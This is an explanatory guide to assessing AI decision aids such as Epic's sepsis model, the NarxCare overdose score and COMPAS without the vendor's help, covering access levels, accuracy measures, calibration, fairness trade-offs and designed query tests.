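# Assessing AI decision aids from outside, without the vendor's cooperation

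## What an outside assessor is asked to do, and with what evidence

An AI decision aid produces an output, such as a score, alert, ranking or recommendation, that informs someone's decision. Courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals use them to identify patients who are likely to get worse. The vendor, meaning the organisation that builds or supplies the aid, often keeps the formula and test results private. Anyone who wants to know how far to rely on the aid must then assess it from outside.

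Suppose a hospital has bought software that scores each patient's risk of returning within 30 days of discharge. A nurse uses the scores to decide which patients to call first. Nobody at the hospital has seen how the software computes the scores or how well it did in the vendor's tests. The managers ask an outside assessor whether the nurse should keep using them.

Hospitals often buy predictive AI from the company that supplies their electronic health records. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimated from a survey of 2,203 hospitals that 69 percent used predictive AI in 2025, and that 74 percent of those users had models from their records supplier. From January 2025, US rules required certified record software to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offered, including its training data, validation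 and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The federal office for health information technology, ONC, has since finalised a deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which takes effect around the end of December 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported that the rule abolishes these "model cards". Vendors may still publish the same facts, but hospitals will have to ask or bargain for them.

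### Evaluation, audit and assurance

The hospital in this example is the deployer, the organisation that uses the aid. A third party is an assessor that is neither vendor nor deployer and has no stake in the result.

An evaluation measures something about the aid, such as how often its warnings come true. An audit systematically checks the aid against a stated claim, expectation or standard, and the verdict can depend on which one is chosen. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the score discriminated against Black defendants, because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the score was equally well calibrated for each group, meaning that its predicted probabilities matched observed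 frequencies equally well. An auditor can confirm both the difference in false alarm rates and the equal calibration from the same data.

Assurance means producing evidence and argument that justify a stated degree of confidence in a system for a stated use. For the readmission score, an assessor might conclude that the nurse can safely use the numbers to set the order of telephone calls but not to refuse anyone a follow-up visit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats audit as one large element of assurance. Drawing on accounting, it describes audits as a search for faults in what a system produces, mostly after deployment. Assurance also examines how people built and run the system, continues through its whole life and aims at improvement. An assessor whom the vendor will not talk to loses much of that inquiry into process, because the developers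 would have to answer the questions.

Authors use terms such as "audit" and "assurance" differently, so a newcomer should check what each author means. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests "evaluation" or "assurance" for a product team's check of its own work, which is almost the opposite of an independent inquiry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for examining the most advanced AI companies, includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit, so most of what an assessor can do without the vendor's cooperation would not count as auditing.

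### Who can see what

Assessors describe their position by how much of the system they can reach.

| Level | What the assessor holds | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Outside researchers, civil society groups, ordinary users |
| Grey-box | Logs and settings, or a limited view of the model's internals | Deployers, trusted outside auditors, some regulators |
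| White-box | The model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) and internal activations, sometimes the training data too | The vendor's own staff, some regulators |

The middle row, grey-box access, covers two different situations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs, prompts and configuration of a deployed system but not the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to the model's internals, such as activations or the probabilities behind an output. A hospital that has five years of logs but no activations is grey-box in the first sense and black-box in the second, so an assessor's report should list the material actually available instead of relying on the label. Dehghantanha and Homayoun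 call the levels idealised because real access is partial, and may include logs without prompts or weights without training data.

Regulators are hard to classify for a similar reason. Vadlamani and colleagues give them grey-box or white-box access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat a regulator investigating after an incident as their typical black-box investigator. Both can be right, because a regulator's access depends largely on whether the law lets it compel disclosure.

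Two other kinds of access normally need the vendor's consent. *Access Denied* (2025) adopts a typology in which "outside-the-box" access covers contextual material such as documentation, methodology and internal evaluations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses "de facto white-box" access to mean that an evaluator can run any process on a model but cannot copy it.

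How much access an assessor needs depends on the question. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA observed that input and output data may be enough to show unlawful discrimination, but investigating the misuse of an advanced language model may require far more access.

### How vendors withhold cooperation

In the plainest case, the vendor refuses to explain how its tool works. Bamboo Health's NarxCare summarises patients' prescription histories for doctors and pharmacists, and more than 20 US states use it with their databases of controlled-drug prescriptions. It also produces an overdose risk score from 000 to 999. According to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, the company did not share the specific formula or address questions about the score's accuracy, though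 it said that it continues to validate the algorithm.

A vendor that refuses to explain its algorithm to journalists or academics may still explain it to customers. Bamboo Health says in its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* that it gives clients the algorithm's inputs and weighting. Epic, the leading US supplier of hospital record software, responded to critics by telling Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see its sepsis model's full formula on their own systems (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). An assessor should therefore ask the deployer what information it already has before concluding that nobody outside the vendor knows how the algorithm works.

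A vendor may also forbid testing by contract. NTIA notes that researchers risk claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement or circumvention of terms of service. Such a ban most directly affects an assessor who wants to run test cases through the aid. It may also stop a hospital from analysing its own patients' records, depending on the wording.

Selective disclosure is harder to recognise, because the assessor receives some information. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual v2.0* (2024), posted on an Indiana state website, gives the inputs to the overdose score, their relative weights and the results of a validation study. The study covered about 400 people who had died of an unintentional overdose and about 32,000 who had not. The company reports a recall of 75 percent (the share of the deaths that the score flags), a specificity of 73 percent (the share of the other people that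 it leaves unflagged) and a precision of 73 percent (the share of flagged people who had in fact died).

These figures cannot all describe that group of people. A recall of 75 percent means 300 flagged deaths. A specificity of 73 percent means that the score also flags 27 percent of the 32,000 others, or 8,640 people. Precision is then 300 / (300 + 8,640), or about 3 percent. The published 73 percent appears only if the two groups are the same size, since 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.27) is roughly 0.73. Presumably the company balanced the groups before calculating precision. A doctor who took the 73 percent as the chance that a flagged patient was among the deaths would overestimate that chance by a factor of more than twenty, even in the company's own sample. The manual's table of score bands implies an even lower precision, because a cut-off of 300 also catches 300 of the deaths but flags 20,000 other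 people.

Finally, the vendor may be out of business, hostile to the deployer, or in a country whose courts and regulators will not help. The assessor can still test the aid at leisure if it runs on the deployer's own machines, but an aid on the vendor's servers becomes unavailable if they shut down, or stays under a hostile vendor's control. Aids built on openly released models are easier to assess. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the makers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek have released at least part of what they built, so users can test performance themselves. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights keeps white-box access to it whatever happens to the company, although the training data may stay hidden.

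### The evidence that remains

Records of the aid's outputs, matched with what happened afterwards, are usually the richest source of evidence. For the readmission score, the assessor needs each patient's score on the day of discharge and a list of the patients who came back. The hospital holds both, so the assessor needs its cooperation but not the vendor's. Many hospitals already do some of this work. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among US hospitals using machine learning in their record systems in 2024, 70.7 percent had evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models and 58.1 percent monitored models after installation. A large minority have not used their records in this way.

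The assessor can design queries to test cases that are missing from the records. For example, the assessor might enter the same invented patient twice, changing only the age, and compare the scores. This requires a working copy of the aid or an account on it, which the deployer normally has to provide if the aid was purchased. NTIA notes that researchers need no special access to probe a system the public can use directly.

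The remaining source is documents or components that the assessor obtains elsewhere, such as a manual on a government website, a court filing or a downloaded model. The assessor then relies on the cooperation of whoever holds the item, perhaps a public agency, a court or another customer. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) used documentation that Bamboo Health released in September 2023 to approximate the NarxCare overdose score. They trained their own models on similar inputs from California's prescription database and a national set of insurance claims. Their models' precision was between 0.01 and 0.32, compared with the vendor's benchmark of 0.75.

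Different base rates alone could produce most of the gap. The California records contain no diagnoses, so the team predicted who would receive medication for opioid use disorder, which about 1 percent of patients did. In the claims data they predicted opioid-related harms, with about one case for every eight non-cases. A score with the recall and specificity in the vendor's 2024 manual would have a precision of about 3 percent in the California records and about 26 percent in the claims. Wang and colleagues caution that the differing data and outcomes limit the comparison, and they do not claim that NarxCare's outputs are wrong. The reconstruction also relied on an older release. Bamboo Health recorded a newer version of the score in its change log three months later, in December 2023.

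### Reliable for which patients, and when

Precision depends on the share of true cases, so a single precision figure means little without a description of the population. The same caution applies to measures that do not depend directly on that share, such as the AUROC, which is the probability that the aid scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 external validation studies, in which researchers tested Epic's scores on patients from outside the development data. Epic's readmission model had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76 among general inpatients at three Duke hospitals, close to the 0.73 that Epic reported from one site. Among 467 Duke patients receiving intravenous-type antibiotics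 outside hospital, its AUROC was 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's deterioration score ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system, and that of the Epic Sepsis Model ranged just as widely elsewhere.

Some of this variation comes from the patients rather than from a defect in the model, because people who are all similarly ill are harder for any score to rank. Whatever the cause, the nurse with the telephone list has no use for a score that cannot rank her patients, even if it performs well on another ward.

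When the data were collected also matters. Bamboo Health trained the overdose score on data from a Midwestern state for 2013 to 2016. In that data, the odds of overdose death were 64 times as high for patients scoring 400 to 499 as for patients scoring below 200. In the later validation data, from another state for 2017 to 2023, they were about 5 times as high. The company warns that the later sample is small, but even the upper end of the margin of error is about 8 times. The different state, the later period and the usual drop in performance on new data probably all contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each did.

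How the score is used needs to be stated as carefully as the population. Bamboo Health says the score serves only to prompt a closer look at a patient's prescription history and does not predict whether the patient will overdose. If doctors in a clinic treat it as a prediction anyway, the assessor has to test how well it predicts overdoses.

### Accurate aids and good decisions

An accurate aid can still fail to improve care. Perhaps the nurse would have telephoned the same patients without it, or the staff see so many warnings that they have stopped reading them. Conversely, a poor score does little harm on a ward where staff ignore it. Patel and colleagues excluded studies that focused on how clinicians responded to the scores, so their figures describe the aids, not the care that followed.

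A score is trustworthy if it performs as its users need it to for a particular use. Trust is an attitude towards the score, so a nurse may trust a bad score or lack trust in a good one.

Staff impressions are weak evidence of calibration because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, and so cannot judge it across a population. The same review distinguishes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement, from poor model performance, and the two need different remedies. Wang and colleagues cite reports of doctors refusing patients pain treatment because of a risk flag, although Bamboo Health tells users never to treat its scores as the sole justification for withholding medication. A more accurate score would not by itself stop doctors from disregarding that instruction.

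Judging the decisions therefore takes more data than judging the aid. The assessor needs to know what the nurse did with each score, and needs some comparison with care given without the score, for example on a ward where the hospital has not yet switched it on.

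## Comparing recorded recommendations with what happened

An assessor can test a decision aid by comparing its past outputs with what later happened to the people concerned. Researchers have tested Epic's sepsis score this way on more than a million hospital stays, and journalists tested COMPAS using only public records. The arithmetic is simple, but the results depend heavily on choices the assessor makes beforehand, and most disputes with vendors are about those choices.

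### From logs to a table of cases

The assessor first asks for every output over a set period, with its time and the version of the aid that produced it. Low scores matter as much as alerts, because a hospital that saved only its alerts can count the false ones but cannot work out how a different threshold would have performed.

Next, the assessor defines the outcome. For the readmission score, this means deciding whether a planned return for chemotherapy or a stay at another hospital counts as a readmission. The assessor should write the definition down before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the one that gives the expected answer. The assessor then links outputs to outcomes, usually by patient number, and checks a sample of the linked records by hand.

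Many aids produce more than one output per person. The current version of Epic's sepsis score updates every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays a week has 672 scores. The assessor can treat the whole stay as one case, usually represented by its highest score, or treat each score as a separate prediction about the next few hours. The first method shows whether the aid ever warned about a patient, while the second is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to believe a new alert.

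Finally, the assessor removes any score produced after the outcome, since it is not a prediction. The assessor also removes scores produced after staff had begun treatment, because they are of little use to staff and can make the aid look much better than it is.

### The measures

With one score and one outcome per case, the assessor picks a threshold above which a score counts as a warning. Each case is then a true positive (TP, correctly flagged), a false positive (FP, wrongly flagged), a false negative (FN, wrongly left unflagged) or a true negative (TN, correctly left unflagged).

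| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of real cases that the aid flags |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged cases that are real |
| Alerts per true case | 1 / PPV | Flagged cases that staff must check to find one real case |

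A useless aid can have a high specificity if it seldom gives an alert. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency*, compared Epic's first sepsis model with a simulated alert that fired at random. Specificity was 95.5 percent for the random alert and 95.3 percent for Epic's model, but sensitivity was about 1 percent for the random alert and 15 percent for Epic's model.

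The AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one real case and one non-case in which the real case has the higher score, with ties counting half. Suppose two septic patients score 8 and 3, and three patients without sepsis score 5, 2 and 1. The septic patient has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

To check calibration, the assessor groups patients by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share who had the outcome. An aid can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for example if it predicts twice the true risk for every patient.

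### The Michigan study of 2021

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days, and early treatment improves survival. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. According to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, the researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients over ten months in 2018 and 2019, and found sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents.

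The hospital used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range. At that threshold the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. Fierce Healthcare reported a specificity of 83 percent.

These figures are enough to work out the PPV by hand. At the study's prevalence of 6.6 percent, 1,000 hospitalisations include 66 with sepsis and 934 without. The model flags 33 percent of the 66, or about 22, and 17 percent of the 934, or about 159. So 22 of 181 flagged patients have sepsis, a PPV of 12 percent, and staff must check about eight patients to find one case. In general:

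PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The researchers also reported 12 percent, so their figures are consistent, unlike those in the NarxCare manual. The same calculation helps with conflicting press reports about how many patients staff would have to check to find one case of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gave the number as 15, while University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gave it as eight, which is the only one of the two that agrees with a PPV of 12 percent. If staff reassessed a patient at every score above the threshold, looking for sepsis that would occur within four hours, they would need 109 assessments per case.

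Epic objected to the threshold. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quoted the company as saying that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. Raising the threshold would not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

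The company also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers cited the same 183 as evidence against the model. These were the septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Of the 1,709 septic patients whom the model missed, 60 percent received timely antibiotics, so about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged roughly one in five of the septic patients whose treatment was late, and it flagged about 38 hospitalisations for each of them. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and how much earlier treatment would start.

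The deeper disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had built the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that the two sides differed over "the onset and timing of sepsis", and did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

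Epic later told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis has no "single, universally accepted definition", and that Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). That is a reasonable defence of not using Sepsis-3, but a weaker one of the choice of onset, because a model that learns to predict when doctors will act can do well by picking up signs that they already suspect sepsis.

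### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether this had happened. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan hospital, they calculated the first model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

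| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of the septic hospitalisations, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. An assessor who counts only the scores from before the formal onset of sepsis therefore still includes many that came after a doctor had acted. The 2021 study appears to have used formal onset as its cut-off, although the university's release describes the cut-off as the clinician's intervention.

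Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input, which probably explains some of the fall. Early scores also use less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's.

The AUROC of 0.47 may somewhat understate how useful the model is. The analysis used the highest score from each hospitalisation. Half the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours, so patients without sepsis generally had more time to reach a high score, which lowers the AUROC. A doctor who orders a lactate test may also only mildly suspect sepsis, so an alert that follows could still help. Even so, the 0.87 does not show whether the model warns anyone in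 time.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a different kind of model, trained on the Sepsis-3 definition, and each health system can adjust it to its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60 percent of septic patients.

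| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV | Flagged scores per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

Version 2 improved on the old model, but by less than the gap between these AUROCs and the 0.63 from 2021, because the patients were different. The new study included people who came to the emergency department and went home the same day, and they are easier for any score to rank below someone with sepsis. On these same encounters, the old model's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 still did better at every site and every threshold.

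The new version also depends less on what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site.

The number of alerts remains a problem. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 flagged scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

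The results in the table also leave out some septic patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who became septic in that time. This removed between 10 and 30 percent of the septic encounters. At Michigan, where it removed 30 percent, a sensitivity of 60 percent among the remaining patients means the model identified about 42 percent of all septic patients. Staff may have recognised many of the excluded patients on their own, but the model did not help to find them.

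### Changing the definition or the unit

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much the choice of outcome matters. They ran version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores, then compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires a culture, antibiotics and signs of organ damage. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals, combines signs of inflammation with organ damage. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, designed for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ damage.

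| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but an alert is more likely to be right under Sepsis-3, largely because more than twice as many patients count as septic under that definition. A vendor and a critic could both quote accurate figures from the same scores and appear to contradict each other.

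Calibration was poor under all three definitions. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5 to 7 percentage points. Only 2.9 percent of patients had sepsis even under the broadest definition, so a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have had a smaller gap. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk, and even at very high thresholds the PPV never passed 50 percent. A hospital can recalibrate such scores from its own records, but until then it should use them only to rank patients.

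The unit of analysis can matter even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model in two ways on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. When every hourly prediction was judged separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for each true one rose to 24.

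Part of the gap comes from how the analysis by stay selects scores. For septic patients, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so a false alarm two days earlier did not count. For everyone else they took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The bias was reversed in the older Michigan data, where patients without sepsis stayed for days. Neither unit of analysis always gives the better result, so an assessor should publish results for both, along with the length of stay in each group.

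Other researchers found higher figures for single predictions. Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.84 with the same eight-hour horizon, but their hospitals had trained the model on local patients, while Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so a model could not score higher just by predicting more sepsis soon after arrival, when staff already know it is most common.

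The length of the prediction window has a similar effect. In two Houston emergency departments, Ostermayer and colleagues found a PPV of 7.6 percent when they counted only sepsis within six hours of the alert, and 31.4 percent when they counted sepsis at any point in the hospital encounter. But with the longer window, half of the alerts for septic patients came after the sepsis had begun.

### COMPAS and public records

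The same method works without a cooperative deployer if the law makes both the scores and the outcomes public. Larson, Mattu and colleagues used a public records request to obtain two years of COMPAS scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica, 2016). They matched the scores to the county's criminal records by name and date of birth, and found matching errors in 3.75 percent of a sample of 400 cases. Their main outcome was a new arrest within two years, and they treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

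| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 45% | 23% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of discrimination on the false positive rates, which differ almost twofold between the two groups. Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan replied for Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016). They argued that a judge sees the score but does not yet know the outcome, so what matters is how often people with a given score reoffend. That rate was similar for both groups.

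Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why an aid generally cannot satisfy both sides. The result follows from the definitions in a few steps. The number of true positives is the sensitivity times the number of people who reoffend. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the number of people who do not reoffend gives:

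False positive rate = sensitivity × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (p / (1 − p))

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. If two groups have different base rates but equal PPV and equal sensitivity, their false positive rates must differ. The only exception of practical interest is a perfect predictor, which has no false positives. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, a score that is calibrated in both groups cannot match the groups on both the average score of reoffenders and the average score of non-reoffenders.

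In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were rearrested. A score with a sensitivity of 60 percent and a PPV of 60 percent for both groups would have false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants, a gap of 16 points. The actual gap was about 21 points, partly because COMPAS had a higher sensitivity for Black defendants (72 percent against 52 percent). The theorem therefore explains much of the gap ProPublica found, but it does not show that the gap was as small as it could have been.

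An assessor should report the base rate, sensitivity, positive predictive value and false positive rate for each group, because calling a score "fair" or "biased" without them leaves out the most important information. The court or the legislature should decide which of these measures ought to be equal across groups, since that depends on how much worse it is to detain someone who would not have reoffended than to release someone who would.

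### When the record of outcomes misleads

All these calculations treat the recorded outcome as the truth, but sometimes the aid has changed that outcome. Suppose the readmission score flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return if nobody called them. The nurse calls all 100 and prevents ten of the returns. The records now show a PPV of 30 percent instead of 40, and it would be lower still if her calls had prevented more returns.

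With sepsis, the bias can have the opposite effect and make alerts look more accurate than they are. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues recognised this risk and found that sepsis rates had not changed after version 2 arrived. That is only partly reassuring, because the older model had already been sending alerts at all four sites. A silent trial, like those at Mass General Brigham and the Boston-area hospitals, avoids both problems. The four health systems could not run one because they already depended on the alerts for patient care.

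Some outcomes never reach the records. Nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have reoffended if released. An arrest is also an imperfect sign of a crime, and if police watch one group more closely, that group's recorded rate of reoffending rises. Septic patients whom nobody treated do not count as septic under Sepsis-3, so when a model flags a patient whom staff overlooked, the flag is not counted as correct.

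If few outcomes are unknown, the assessor can at least set limits on the PPV. Suppose the readmission score flagged 1,000 patients, of whom 200 were readmitted, 700 were not and 100 moved away. The PPV is between 20 percent, if none of those 100 were readmitted elsewhere, and 30 percent, if all of them were.

Uneven follow-up causes a similar error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had required two full years of records for people who did not reoffend but not for people who did. This kept too many reoffenders in the data and raised the apparent two-year reoffending rate from about 36 percent to 45 percent. The error changed the predictive values but hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

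### Small groups and other hospitals

Reliable figures for a subgroup require enough actual cases, however many patients there are in total. The Mass General Brigham data include 1,397 obstetric admissions, with only one case of sepsis under the CDC's definition. The AUROC for that group was 0.04 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05). This means only that the one septic woman had a low score, not that the model ranks obstetric patients almost exactly backwards. The interval is misleadingly narrow because the researchers calculated it by resampling their own data, where every septic case drawn was the same woman. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, which also identified one case, the AUROC was 0.80.

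Readers can easily miss that an estimate is based on too few cases. Tuttle and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 35 percent for patients under 34, but they had only 54 septic hospitalisations in that group, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 24 to 49 percent. To measure a sensitivity near 60 percent to within five points either way, an assessor needs about 370 septic hospitalisations. At the 3.3 percent sepsis rate in those hospitals, that takes about 11,000 hospitalisations in total for each subgroup of interest.

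Even a large, careful study may not show how well a model will work at another hospital. Among nine hospitals in the review by Patel and colleagues, the first sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worst at the two hospitals where about 12 percent of patients had sepsis, and best at two where fewer than 5 percent did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the researchers who collected the data also found worse results where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

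Epic told TechTarget that the review mostly covered its first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has localisation features designed to handle such differences between sites. The four-system study only partly supports this. All four systems had adjusted version 2 to their own patients, but the threshold needed to catch 60 percent of septic patients still ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer cases than Emory does. Each hospital therefore has to repeat the comparison on its own records before choosing a threshold, and keep checking in case the patients or the model change.

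## Testing an aid with designed queries

Designed queries cover cases missing from the records. They need no outcome data, so an assessor can run them before a hospital relies on the aid. But the assessor chooses the cases, and an aid that does well on them may still do badly on real patients.

### Four kinds of query test

The simplest test uses cases with known answers. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small example, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Britain's NHS 111 symptom checker on invented patients. Five of the patients needed an emergency department. Both chatbots sent all five there, while the symptom checker referred one, who had acute glaucoma, for a telephone call with a nurse.

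Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 patient descriptions, or vignettes, for ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the right level of urgency for each, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

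Known-answer tests suit aids that give definite answers. They work less well for risk scores. If an aid estimates that one invented patient has a 30 percent risk of readmission, nobody can mark that answer right or wrong.

Matched pairs, which are identical except for one attribute such as age, avoid this difficulty. If the aid always gives the same output for the same input, a single changed score proves that the attribute affects the result for that patient. If outputs vary at random, the assessor needs many pairs. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each vignette in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion such as "it's nothing serious". In borderline cases, adding such an opinion raised the share of changed recommendations from 3 to 13 percent, although nearly all the changed recommendations were still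 medically acceptable. Race had no statistically significant effect, but the data were compatible with a difference in missed urgency between Black and white patients from −8 to +14 percentage points, a range too wide to rule out discrimination.

A metamorphic test checks a relation that must hold between two answers, even if nobody knows what either answer should be. For example, entering the same weight in pounds instead of kilograms should not change a patient's readmission score. ChatGPT Health failed a test of this kind, which used a vignette about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions without blood tests and in none of the 16 versions with normal blood tests. Normal results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so the banner should have appeared in both sets.

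The fourth method is to fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that describes what the aid computes. Suppose the readmission score runs from 0 to 100. The assessor enters 2,000 invented patients and finds that a short formula closely reproduces the scores by adding 8 points for each admission in the past year and 3 points for each decade of age. The usual measure of closeness is R², the share of the variation in the aid's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The assessor can then ask a doctor whether the formula makes sense.

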